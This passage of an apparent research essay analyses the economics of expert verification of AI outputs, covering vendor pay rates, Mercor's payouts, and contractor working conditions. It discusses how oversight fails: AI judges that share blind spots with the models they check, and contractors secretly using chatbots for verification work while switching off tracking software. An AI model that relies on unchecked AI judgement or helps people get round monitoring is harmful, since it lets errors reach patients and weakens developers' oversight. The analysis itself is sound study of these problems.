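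Huang and colleagues fit the model to 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician, only to illustrate the method. The clinician got 17 cases completely right alone and 15 with AI, while AI alone got 14 right. Working with AI took about a third less time. The fitted model implies that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. A difference of one or two cases is far too small to test the theory.

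A contractor for a data vendor may be in a similar position to the worker in the model. If her pay stops after 3.5 hours and she never learns whether her answer key was right, she has little to gain from a fifth hour of checking. Making the developer liable would improve her work only if it led to her being paid for careful checking. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding checking effort makes more workers check, if the employer can observe it.

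### Whether experience makes a check dearer

In their main model, Catalini and colleagues hold pay fixed (ζ = 0), so more experience always makes a check cheaper. But when they predict which fields will get the experts, they assume that ζ is above 1, so more experience makes a check more expensive. They don't estimate ζ in either case.

The choice matters for policy. If ζ is below 1, training more experienced verifiers lowers the cost of a check, so the budget covers checks on more outputs. If ζ is above 1, the formula implies that the same training raises the cost. Catalini and colleagues recommend training, which fits their main model better than it fits their prediction about scarce experts.

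Part of the conflict comes from using S for both one person's experience and the whole workforce's. A very experienced cardiologist may charge more than her colleagues, but if there were many more cardiologists like her, they would probably all have to charge less. So training could make checks cheaper even though the most experienced people still charged the most.

The formula also assumes that someone with ten times the experience needs a tenth of the time. If experience means years of practice, this is unlikely. A lawyer with 20 years of practice has ten times the experience of one with two years, but she won't read a contract ten times as fast. She is also unlikely to earn 16 times as much, as a ζ of 1.2 would require.

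The cost of a check rises with expertise if pay rises faster than speed. If the senior lawyer earns three times as much and works twice as fast, her checks cost 1.5 times as much. The "cost disease" could therefore occur with ζ well below 1. Testing for it would require data on the same people's pay, time per check, and share of errors found. Without a measure of errors, a junior who spends five minutes on a check and misses a wrong dose would appear to be good value.

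### Whether a longer delay makes a check dearer

In the formula, the cost of checking for an error doubles if the error takes twice as long to become apparent. This doesn't fit the apixaban question, because a physician can compare the dose with the prescribing rule in a few minutes, whether a mistake would cause a stroke next week or next year.

An error does more damage the longer it takes to show. If a chatbot gives 100 patients a month the wrong dose, the error affects 1,200 patients if it takes a year to show, instead of 100 if it shows after a month. A longer delay therefore makes an early check more valuable, which should raise the budget for checks as well as any cost of taking responsibility.

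Catalini and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a company pays an expert to take responsibility for the outcome as well as for the time spent checking. This is plausible for an investor who has to live with a decision for ten years, but less so for a contractor whose pay ends when she submits the task. Even when an expert does take responsibility, an insurer would base the price on the likelihood and size of a claim, rather than simply multiplying her hourly pay by the number of years.

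A more realistic model would add the verifier's pay multiplied by the time spent checking, and the expected cost of being responsible for mistakes. Long delays in finding out whether the verifier was right would then matter most where she or her employer can be sued. They could also reduce the supply of verifiers, since people learn more slowly when feedback takes years.

### The missing junior loop

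Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of verifiers to shrink because AI is taking over the routine work on which beginners learn. They call this the "missing junior loop". In the simple version of their model, experience grows with time spent on routine work or deliberate practice and fades at a steady rate. It eventually settles at

S = (routine work + practice) / rate of fading

Suppose lawyers spend 40% of their time on routine work and none on practice, such as simulated cases, and 10% of their experience fades each year. Experience settles at 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. If AI then takes over three-quarters of the routine work, experience declines towards 1. With pay fixed, a check would cost about 40% more after five years and eventually four times as much. To prevent the decline, lawyers would have to spend 30% of their time on practice.

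Someone would have to pay for that practice. Companies hesitate to teach skills that employees can take to a rival, as Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains. Law firms have avoided this problem by billing clients $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by first-year associates, so the associates' work pays for their training. If AI reviews the contracts, the firms lose that income.

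AI can also make training more profitable, because a fully trained lawyer may get more done with it. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) compare these effects by dividing the value of what a trained person produces with AI by the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), apprenticeships remain at least as profitable as before AI. For example, if a trained lawyer with AI produces $300,000 of work a year and AI alone produces $100,000, the ratio is 3, which is above the threshold. If AI alone improves to $150,000 and the lawyer's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2 and the apprenticeship is at risk.

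Learning can suffer even if no junior loses a job, so job numbers alone can't show whether a profession is losing expertise. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models beginners who learn by working beside experts. If AI lets the best experts work with fewer beginners, some beginners move to weaker mentors and later become weaker mentors themselves. The opposite happens if AI saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more beginners.

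The evidence so far is mostly about jobs. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace work rather than assist with it. These findings are consistent with a missing junior loop, but they don't measure what the remaining juniors are learning.

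The loop can't explain much of today's difficulty in hiring experts, since a cardiologist with 15 years' experience trained before chatbots existed. In the short run it may help data vendors, because graduates who can't find a junior job may accept low-paid checking work. The shortage would come later, when those graduates should have become senior. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes giving juniors some work to do without AI and accepting lower quality for now.

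### The codifier's curse

Experts may also help replace themselves. When a physician corrects a model's answer, she creates data that a developer can use to train the next model. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". In an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini said it affects legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage as well as software.

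In the model, an expert should sell an hour of judgement only if the pay exceeds the present value of the future earnings she will lose by selling it. Suppose a tax lawyer can earn $150 for an hour of grading, but the data from that hour will reduce her earnings by $20 a year for ten years. If she discounts future money at 5% a year, the loss is worth about $154 today, so she should refuse. At 15%, it is worth about $100, so she should accept.

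This condition leaves out what else she could do with the hour. If she could earn $120 from a client, she gains only $30 from grading and should refuse at either rate.

She should also count only the loss she could prevent by refusing. If another tax lawyer would sell the same knowledge, her earnings will fall whatever she does, and she may as well take any offer above her reservation wage. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person makes the best choice for themselves and everyone ends up worse off.

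The curse is therefore a poor explanation for a shortage of ordinary doctors or lawyers, who can't easily agree to hold out together. It could matter in very narrow fields. If only 40 people can check a certain kind of proof, each has more reason to ask for a high price.

It is also unclear whether the curse would weaken oversight. A correction that teaches a model the apixaban rule removes errors that someone would otherwise have to catch, and Catalini and colleagues themselves say expert data helps keep AI closer to what people want. But oversight could weaken if a model learns the common cases, demand for experts falls, and too few remain to catch mistakes in the rare ones.

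### Using AI to check AI

A company that can't afford an expert can use an AI judge instead. In the economic model, the cost of an AI judge falls towards zero as computing power grows, so any company can eventually afford one. Catalini and colleagues warn that the judge may have the same blind spots as the system it checks, particularly if the two have a similar design and were trained on similar data.

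Suppose a model gets the dose wrong in 10% of its answers. An AI judge that misses one error in ten lets through wrong doses in 1% of answers. But if both systems learnt the same outdated rule, the judge might miss eight errors in ten, and 8% of answers would be wrong. A company that believed the 1% figure might use the model more widely and do more harm than if it knew the answers were unchecked.

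Catalini and colleagues assume that blind spots shared by an AI judge and the system it checks are a large problem, and trials of AI judges can measure how large. Human verifiers can also share blind spots, as when two physicians learnt from the same outdated guideline. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing an AI judge with different training, or by giving it a rubric that contains an expert's knowledge.

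Shared blind spots are much less of a problem when a computer can apply fixed rules. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean won't accept a false step just because it sounds convincing. By contrast, the right dose for a patient depends partly on facts outside the text, such as weight and kidney function, which a program can't confirm by reading the answer.

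Unreliable AI checks could also damage the market for reliable checks. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) describes a market in which AI-generated assurances make genuine and fraudulent goods look alike, so both sell at the same price, as in Akerlof's used-car problem. If buyers can't tell a cheap AI certificate from a physician's careful review, companies that pay for the review can't charge more for it.

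*Theory Slop* asks why a system as capable as the one Catalini and colleagues describe would need people to check it. A reliable enough system might not need a check on each answer, but people would still have to decide what counts as a good answer, which a more capable checker can't settle by itself. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) distinguishes checking work from specifying what is wanted, and argues that automatic checks remove only the effort of checking. Much of what data vendors now buy is specification. For example, a physician who writes a rubric for the apixaban question decides how much weight to give the explanation relative to the dose, and an AI judge needs that decision before it can grade answers.

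## Market records: what experts are offered and how many take the work

Data vendors advertise hourly rates on public job boards, and some publish how much they pay out and how many experts have signed up. These records allow a rough test of the theory. Vendors would have to raise pay a lot to buy more of experts' time if experts were scarce, but could grow quickly without paying much more if many professionals were looking for work.

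### Advertised pay

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects rates from vendors' job boards and compares each vendor's median. On 4 December 2026, the boards had 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Among roles open to US residents, the widest gap was in "Law, Medicine & Finance", where Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24.

That category is broader than its name. It also includes AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, a Mercor role that pays $80 to $90 an hour for testing AI models on mineral exploration data, so the two medians may cover quite different jobs. Medians for single fields are a better comparison, but they include roles that recruit outside the United States, which accounts for part of the gaps.

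| Field | Highest median at any vendor | Lowest median at any vendor | Vendors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year at $180 an hour would earn $360,000, a normal income for an American doctor. At $37 an hour they would earn $74,000, closer to a nurse's pay. A lawyer would earn $282,000 at the highest median rate and $40,000 at the lowest, and few full-time lawyers in the United States earn that little. The comparison makes contract work look better paid than it is, because contractors pay for their own holidays and health insurance and seldom get 2,000 hours of work. Still, the best rates can compete with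 professional jobs, while the lowest would mostly attract students, people between jobs and professionals in poorer countries.

Large pay gaps between vendors remain when the comparison is limited to roles open to US residents. Across ten kinds of work, the highest-paying vendor typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one. In mathematics and science, AfterQuery's median was $114 and Invisible's was $37. If the jobs were alike and people could move freely between them, Invisible would lose its applicants to AfterQuery. AfterQuery's work may be harder, or AfterQuery may reject most applicants. Many applicants may also never see the better offer, which would give vendors the kind of power over pay that Dube and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk.

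Some advertisements go higher. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Vendors will offer these rates for a few people, but most people's earnings can't be inferred from them, because an advertisement at $400 might hire one attorney while another at $50 hires hundreds of people. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

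Advertised pay can also be far above the effective wage. Language workers on the Outlier platform told AlgorithmWatch that they earned about $4 or $5 an hour once they counted unpaid time.

### How many people do the work

Mercor has released enough figures to estimate how many hours of work it buys. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, reported Mercor's payouts and average rate at the time of its October 2025 funding round. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) gave new figures in January. By the summer of 2026, Mercor was reporting payouts of $4 million a day and an average rate of more than $95 an hour on its website.

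| | October 2025 | January 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to contractors each day | $1.5 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Average hourly rate | $85 | $86 | $95 |
| Hours this would buy each day | 17,600 | 23,300 | 42,100 |
| Minutes a day for each of 30,000 people | 35 | 47 | 84 |

The last row depends on a headcount that hardly changes between reports. Data Phoenix wrote in October that Mercor was paying more than 30,000 contractors. In January, Mercor told Angelo that it had hired 30,000 during 2025, about 80% of them in the United States. In August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, again put the number at 30,000. Either the same number of people were working more than twice as long, or the headcount was out of date. If each person still worked 35 minutes a day, Mercor would have needed about 72,000 people by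 the summer.

Hours vary widely among contractors, so the average of 84 minutes a day may not be typical. Angelo reports that some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. If all 30,000 had worked at least 10 hours a week in January, Mercor would have paid at least $25.8 million a week. It was paying about $14 million, so many must have been working very little or not at all.

The number of registered experts is even less informative. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that Mercor has more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If they shared $4 million a day equally, each would get 80 cents. The 30,000 contractors are 0.6% of five million, so nearly everyone in the network must be waiting for work or have stopped looking for it. Labelbox, another data vendor, also says it has millions of experts. Many people may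 have registered with both, so adding the two networks would count them twice.

Some of the paid work is not expert verification, but its hours are counted in the same total as those of experts such as cardiologists. One Mercor contractor in Angelo's article, who had a background in news and social-media marketing, watched videos, transcribed what happened in them and rated the quality of AI-generated ones.

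Even with that work included, 42,100 hours a day equals between 5,000 and 7,500 full-time jobs, depending on whether Mercor pays out five or seven days a week. The United States has about a million doctors and more than a million lawyers. One vendor's demand is small compared with these large professions, but it could still exceed the supply of experts in a narrow speciality.

### Rapid growth with a small rise in pay

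Between October 2025 and the summer of 2026, the hours Mercor paid for rose by about 140%, while its average pay rate rose by about 12%. If supply had responded to pay as weakly as it did on Mechanical Turk, a 12% rise would have brought in only about 1% more hours. More likely, many people were already willing to work at the old rate, but Mercor had no work for them. This would fit the experience of the writer in Dzieza's article who got few of the Mercor projects on offer.

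There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. First, an average can hide a shortage in one field. Mercor could have doubled what it paid cardiologists and kept its average near $95 by also hiring more lower-paid generalists. Its listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour to postgraduate students and to graduates with two or three years' experience.

Second, some of Mercor's growth came from business that a rival lost. Data Phoenix reports that Mercor benefited when AI developers cut ties with Scale AI after Meta invested $14 billion in Scale. Some of the experts may have moved to Mercor with the projects, in which case Mercor's growth overstates the increase in experts' hours across the industry.

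Other vendors were also growing. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* put Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January 2026. Annualised revenue is what a company would take in over a year if its recent sales continued. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025 and $20 billion in November 2026. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* gives earlier valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI and $2.2 billion for Turing, another vendor.

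*Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, attributes the vast majority of this spending to about five companies. With so few buyers, the market can change quickly when one ends a large project. Large buyers can also press vendors for lower prices, and vendors can pass the cuts on to contractors.

### What an expert hour costs a developer

A developer pays a vendor such as Mercor more than the expert receives. The investor-research site Sacra puts Mercor's gross revenue, which is everything customers paid, including the contractors' share, at $614 million for the first half of 2026. Mercor's payouts rose from about $2 million to $4 million a day over roughly the same period, so they may have averaged about $3 million a day.

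- If Mercor paid that amount every day of the week, contractors received about $543 million, or 88% of the revenue.
- If it paid that amount only on weekdays, they received about $390 million, or 64%.

An expert who earns $95 an hour would then cost the developer about $108 to $150. The true figure could be outside that range because the average payout is a guess and Mercor sells products other than experts' time. The vendor's share has to cover recruitment, reviewing and software as well as profit. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

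Developers often buy finished tasks rather than hours of work. For an article published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training tasks. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and, in rare cases, as much as $20,000. At $108 to $150 an hour, $2,000 pays for 13 to 19 hours, about as long as a ProfBench task took its author.

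Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. If a task costs $1,000, all of it for experts' time, doubling their pay would raise the combined cost of the task and the computing from $3,400 to $4,400, or by 29%. A developer could justify this large increase if better tasks prevented enough wasted computing. A badly written task costs almost as much to train on as a good one, but the model learns less from it or learns something false.

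Given these numbers, developers can probably afford to pay more for experts whose work goes into training. They may still prefer not to, because the current rate attracts enough people or because they can't tell whether higher pay would improve the work.

### Spending on human data and on computing

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as computing. They divided the combined revenue of vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor by the computing cost of training six leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

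The comparison leaves out most of the computing, because Zhu and Kang counted only each model's final training run. Developers also run many experiments and train models that they never release. The vendors' revenue, by contrast, covers everything customers bought, not only what went into the six models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024. If the other developers had a similar share, human data cost about 0.3 times as much as research computing, not 3.1 times. At the Chinese developer MiniMax, the share was 22.6%, which would give a ratio of 0.7.

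Zhu and Kang also looked at individual models, including MiniMax's M1, which was trained on about 140,000 samples in a stage that cost about $500,000 in computing. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much. But that is only a tenth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing over about a year, according to Denain and Wu. The $100 is a guess at what people would charge, and some of the samples may have come from another model.

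More recent estimates support the same conclusion. willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, estimates that developers spend roughly $7 billion a year at data vendors, not counting in-house work, and *Feeding the machine* cites insiders' estimates of over $10 billion. Neither figure comes from published accounts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At that pace, the two companies would spend about $90 billion in a year, and the whole industry's spending on human data would equal 8 to 11% of that. The share would be higher if one counted only computing for research, since much of the two companies' computing serves users.

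The proportion may be even smaller at OpenAI. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast that OpenAI would spend $500 million a year to acquire training data, and less later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) reports that the company spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, so the data would be less than 3% of that. The forecast may leave out some expert work, such as testing. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai doesn't resolve the question, because it has no separate category for human data.

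Zhu and Kang conclude that human data will become the bottleneck for AI progress if current trends continue. High spending alone can't show this, because developers might spend billions on experts who are easy to find, or very little on a speciality in which they would buy ten times as much if they could. The small share does suggest that developers have room to pay more where an expert's judgement is valuable enough.

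### Little-documented languages

The case for a real scarcity of people is strongest for languages with little digital text, which researchers call low-resource languages. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, argues that qualified evaluators are exceptionally scarce for many of them. An evaluator has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is fluent, accurate, safe and culturally appropriate, which takes more than the ability to read the language. Some early projects had only one annotator for a language, so researchers couldn't check that person's judgments against anyone else's.

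Marivate reports that AI developers and researchers have reached few of the languages of Africa, Southeast Asia and the Americas. Africa has 2,144 languages, but AfroBench, one of the broadest tests, covers 64, and regional language models serve only 20. In Southeast Asia, the SEACrowd collection covers 36 of about 1,300 indigenous languages. Tests for the indigenous languages of the Americas cover fewer than 25 of over 1,000.

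These counts show where tests are missing, but not why. A language with ten million speakers may lack a test because nobody has paid for one. Marivate writes that the people who do this work often receive no pay, so better offers might attract many more evaluators in languages with more speakers. His survey draws on selected papers rather than a count of evaluators. He works in the field, so he knows the problem directly but also has a stake in it.

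The limit is much harder to overcome in a small language, especially when the work also needs professional knowledge. If a language has 50,000 speakers and one in 2,000 is a doctor, only 25 people could check an answer about apixaban in that language. If one in a hundred of those doctors were willing to do this work, a vendor would probably find nobody.

Money may not be the main obstacle either. Marivate describes communities that have supplied language data for years without recognition or control over its use. Many now want to own the data and decide who may use it. Such agreements take time and trust, which a vendor that needs evaluators for a two-week project does not have.

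Advertised rates give little sign that vendors see language skills as scarce. Angelo found Mercor offering $10 an hour for bilingual experts and up to $150 for finance experts. Ten dollars may be enough to recruit Spanish speakers in some countries, but it is not evidence of what a doctor who speaks a language with 50,000 speakers would accept.

### Narrow specialities

Specialists usually earn more than generalists in the same profession. The recruiting company Pin lists $250 to $450 an hour at Surge AI for medical fellows, who are doctors training in a subspecialty such as cardiology, and $130 to $170 at Mercor for primary care physicians. The size of the gap is uncertain because Pin gathered these rates from other publications and the two vendors may pay differently for the same doctor.

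A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that few people can do the work. Lawyers and doctors expect high pay because their other work pays well, and both professions are large. The geophysics role pays $80 to $90 an hour, only about 50% more than the $50 to $60 for a generalist with a MacBook, even though far fewer people can interpret a mineral survey. The role is open to people in most countries, and a vendor may need only a few of them.

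Physics provides better evidence of scarcity. A rate of $170 an hour is equivalent to $340,000 a year, well above what most university physicists earn, so their pay for other work can't easily explain it. Wang and colleagues also had trouble finding physicists for ProfBench, despite good pay. This suggests that in some scientific fields vendors have already raised pay above what professionals usually earn and still don't find all the people they want. However, one advertised rate and one project can't show how common this is.

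### Surplus professionals and scarce specialists

The market can be read as showing that vendors have more professionals than they need. Bloomberg Law reports that this work is emerging as the job market for office workers falters, although it says demand for advanced AI is driving the work. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online research and data work, according to PYMNTS. People keep joining Mercor's network although the company pays only a small fraction of its members. Vendors also continue to advertise for lawyers at $20 an hour, which suggests that at least some apply.

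If people do the work because they have lost other jobs, the supply of experts for oversight depends on a weak economy. If hiring improved, the best verifiers could leave first, since they would have the best offers. Vendors would then lose experts even though the number of qualified people had not changed.

On the other reading, most applicants are not the people developers need. A network of five million can contain too many writers and too few physicists, or plenty of people with the right degree but too few who work carefully. One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the difficult part was managing them and controlling quality. A researcher at a smaller AI developer asked how a company could make sure its contractors weren't using chatbots to do the tasks.

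The problem they describe is closer to Akerlof's used-car problem than to a shortage of lawyers or doctors. Suppose 500 lawyers apply for a project, 50 of them would do it well, and testing each applicant costs $100. The vendor spends $50,000 to find those 50, or $1,000 for each good lawyer. If higher pay brings in another 500 applicants of the same quality, the vendor can find another 50 good lawyers, but each still costs $1,000 to identify. Higher pay would help more if it attracted better applicants, or if it kept good lawyers from leaving so that the vendor didn't have to find replacements.

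Vendors have reasons to describe experts as both scarce and plentiful. Mercor's website calls human expertise a bottleneck, which helps justify a high price, and advertises a network of more than five million experts, which reassures customers that Mercor can deliver. Both statements could be accurate, but a developer can't use them to work out how many cardiologists would take a job at a given rate.

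Vendors could provide better evidence by publishing, for each project, how many qualified people applied at each rate, how many passed a test of their work, how long each role stayed open and how many people left early. If a cardiology project filled in two days at $150 an hour, a national shortage of cardiologists would be an unlikely explanation for a developer's failure to hire them at $40. If half the roles on the same project stayed unfilled at $400, the cause would more likely be a lack of suitable people or the terms of the work than low pay.

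Today's figures may also be a poor guide to a much larger market. Foody told Advisor Perspectives that he wants to increase the number of Mercor's contractors "by many orders of magnitude". Two orders of magnitude would mean 3 million people, more than all the doctors and lawyers in the United States. Mercor is also starting to sell to ordinary companies, which would compete with AI developers for the same experts. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds tests for only 208 of 923 occupations, so developers may not yet have tried to hire verifiers in many fields where they would be hard to find.

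## Interviews, surveys and court cases: what the work is like and why experts leave

Job advertisements show what vendors offer, but people often find out what the work is like only after they accept. Three investigations draw on workers' accounts. For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza spoke to more than 30 data workers, most of whom feared retaliation and asked for pseudonyms. AlgorithmWatch contacted over 200 on four continents and interviewed more than 50 in depth, many of them contractors for Scale AI's Outlier platform. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the nonprofit TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them.

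The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks. People with a complaint are more likely to answer a survey like that. If a third of the workforce were unhappy and those workers were three times as likely to respond as contented ones, they would make up 60% of respondents. Most respondents were probably not doing expert verification work, since their median pay was $15 an hour and many rated search results or chatbot answers for vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic.

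The interviews are therefore better evidence of how a particular rule affects someone's pay and work than of how many people it affects. They also leave out experts who read an advertisement and decided not to apply, and those experts matter most to the question of a shortage.

### Sudden stops and unpaid waiting

A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya had been on her first project for two days when Mercor paused it. Mercor cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for an apartment. The next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes after she signed. On that project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to finish as many as possible before the tasks ran out.

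Two-thirds of the respondents in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time without tasks. The median respondent was paid for 29 hours a week. At $15 an hour, someone paid for 29 hours who also waited eight hours without pay would effectively earn about $11.76 an hour.

Some waits are much longer. Workers at Mindrift, another data platform, told the Pulitzer Center that they had waited weeks or even months after onboarding without getting any tasks, while the company celebrated recruiting its ten-thousandth member. A Mindrift spokesperson said the number of tasks fluctuates with demand and some people start immediately.

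Irregular work favours people who can start at once. A cardiologist with a clinic the next morning can't stay near a computer all evening the way an unemployed writer can. A language worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch about emails that announced tasks at one in the morning. The tasks were gone by the time the worker woke up. If vendors give tasks to whoever responds first, they may lose busy professionals who would have accepted the hourly rate.

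Vendors have some reason to work this way. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that a client may drop a purchase after the vendor has trained a thousand people for it. Mercor's spokesperson said many complaints came from workers who had expected a full-time job. A vendor could still warn people that a project is uncertain and pay them for a minimum number of hours, but it has little reason to do so if contractors cost it nothing while they wait.

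### Lower rates and shorter time limits

Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed described projects where the tasks became harder while pay and time limits fell. Katya's third Mercor project was almost the same as her first, except that she also had to find questions that the model got wrong. She had no extra time for this and earned $8 an hour less. If her first project paid the $45 an hour that drew her to apply, this was a cut of 18%.

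Workers who moved from Mercor's Musen project to Nova in November 2025 had their pay cut from $21 an hour to $16, VnExpress reports. The new rate was below California's minimum wage. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit in states where the minimum wage was above the project's rate, but that people already on the project could continue. Thousands joined Nova. Katya decided the pay was too low and applied for a job in a coffee shop, where she would at least know her hours.

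Workers on Nova tagged Instagram videos, so their experience is weak evidence of whether a lawyer or physician would accept a 24% pay cut. Someone with clients waiting could leave more easily than most of the people on Nova, many of whom needed the money for rent.

Shorter time limits can cut pay more than a lower rate does. A retail expert who wrote difficult questions about inventory software told Dzieza that her target fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. Someone who still needs eight hours for such a task but records only three and a half effectively earns 44% of the advertised rate.

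Dzieza's interviews show why people would leave hours unrecorded. Chris, a television producer who works for Mercor, saw colleagues admit on the project's chat that a task had taken too long, and the next day they were gone. He began switching off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and worked unpaid once he reached the limit. The vendor also gets bad information this way, because if everyone who needs five hours stops the clock at three and a half, the limit will look reasonable.

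More than half of the survey respondents who had to meet an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker described having five minutes to check whether a video broke YouTube's rules, though the video might be three hours long. Some workers skip such tasks or pass them on, which protects accuracy if somebody with more time picks them up.

On some Outlier projects, a worker who runs out of time earns nothing. An American teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours on a document in which the system had flagged two errors. The teacher fixed one, couldn't find the other, and faced losing all the pay for the task. Another former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model misbehave, with no pay if it didn't. If a worker succeeds half the time, the effective wage is half the advertised rate. It falls further as models improve,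 even if the vendor doesn't change the advertised rate.

Unpaid training has a similar effect, especially for people who don't stay long. John, who was about to begin a doctorate in literature in Britain, spent 36 paid hours on Outlier tasks over three months and 12 unpaid hours on training, which reduced his effective pay from $15 an hour to $11.25. He has since stopped taking tasks.

### Monitoring, rejected work and secrecy

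Mercor requires contractors to install tracking software on their computers. The program that Chris used, Insightful, tracked his work to the second and displayed a prompt to check whether he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Such a program may record a physician as idle while they read a printed guideline or spend five minutes thinking about a difficult case. Careful checking often involves long periods without typing, so the most careful people may lose the most pay.

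Vendors say they need the software to count hours and to stop contractors from using AI. They do have to prevent fraud, because without any record a contractor could claim eight hours for a task that took one, and the developer would pay for all eight.

Rejected work is another source of unpaid hours. Mindrift, for instance, pays for each task that a worker completes accurately. If a vendor offers the equivalent of $60 an hour but rejects one task in five, the worker earns $48 an hour. People can improve if they learn why their work was rejected, but some workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they got no explanation. Only 14% of respondents thought their employer had made its standards completely clear.

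A former Outlier worker with expertise in business described being marked down by a reviewer who had no such expertise. Managers suggested doing more good tasks to raise the average instead of appealing. This gives experts a reason to write what a non-expert will recognise as correct. For example, if a physician adds an unusual exception to a rubric about apixaban and a reviewer who doesn't know about the exception marks it as a mistake, the physician may leave out the next one.

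Some vendors also recruit experts but hardly use their expertise. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had looked for biologists but gave them the same tasks as it gave people without advanced degrees. According to their report, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This saves the cost of finding a specialist, but raters may miss errors in the parts they don't understand, such as a wrong dose.

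Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that AI developers have "pricing power" because contractors can't show other vendors their work. This secrecy probably hurts people more if contracting is their main job. A practising lawyer may not care, since she can point to her legal career.

### Chatbots as hidden verifiers

When the retail expert's time limit reached three and a half hours, she switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a question they couldn't answer. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI, and had it rewrite the text to sound more human. Mercor was paying for an expert's question and had no easy way to tell that much of the thinking came from chatbots.

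Others have used chatbots to do the judging, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026). The report says that Mercor's tracking software is meant to stop contractors from "using AI to critique the AI". Employees of data companies told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to keep AI-written work out of their data.

The harm depends on what the contractor asks the chatbot to do. Using it to correct a rubric's grammar is fairly harmless. But suppose a physician has ten minutes to judge a model's answer about apixaban. She pastes it into a chatbot, which wrongly replies that an 82-year-old man should take half the dose because of his age alone, and she agrees without checking the rule. The developer then records the chatbot's mistake as a physician's judgement. If the developer's model has learnt the same wrong rule, this label error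 (a wrong judgement or answer key) will reinforce the fault that the developer hired her to find.

Tighter monitoring may not stop contractors from cheating, because they can use a second computer or a phone, or switch the tracker off and give up the pay for those minutes, as the retail expert did. More time per task would remove one reason to cheat, but some people would still do it to earn more per hour. The interviews show that contractors cheat under pressure, but they give no reliable estimate of how many.

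### Programmers who did not want to work without AI

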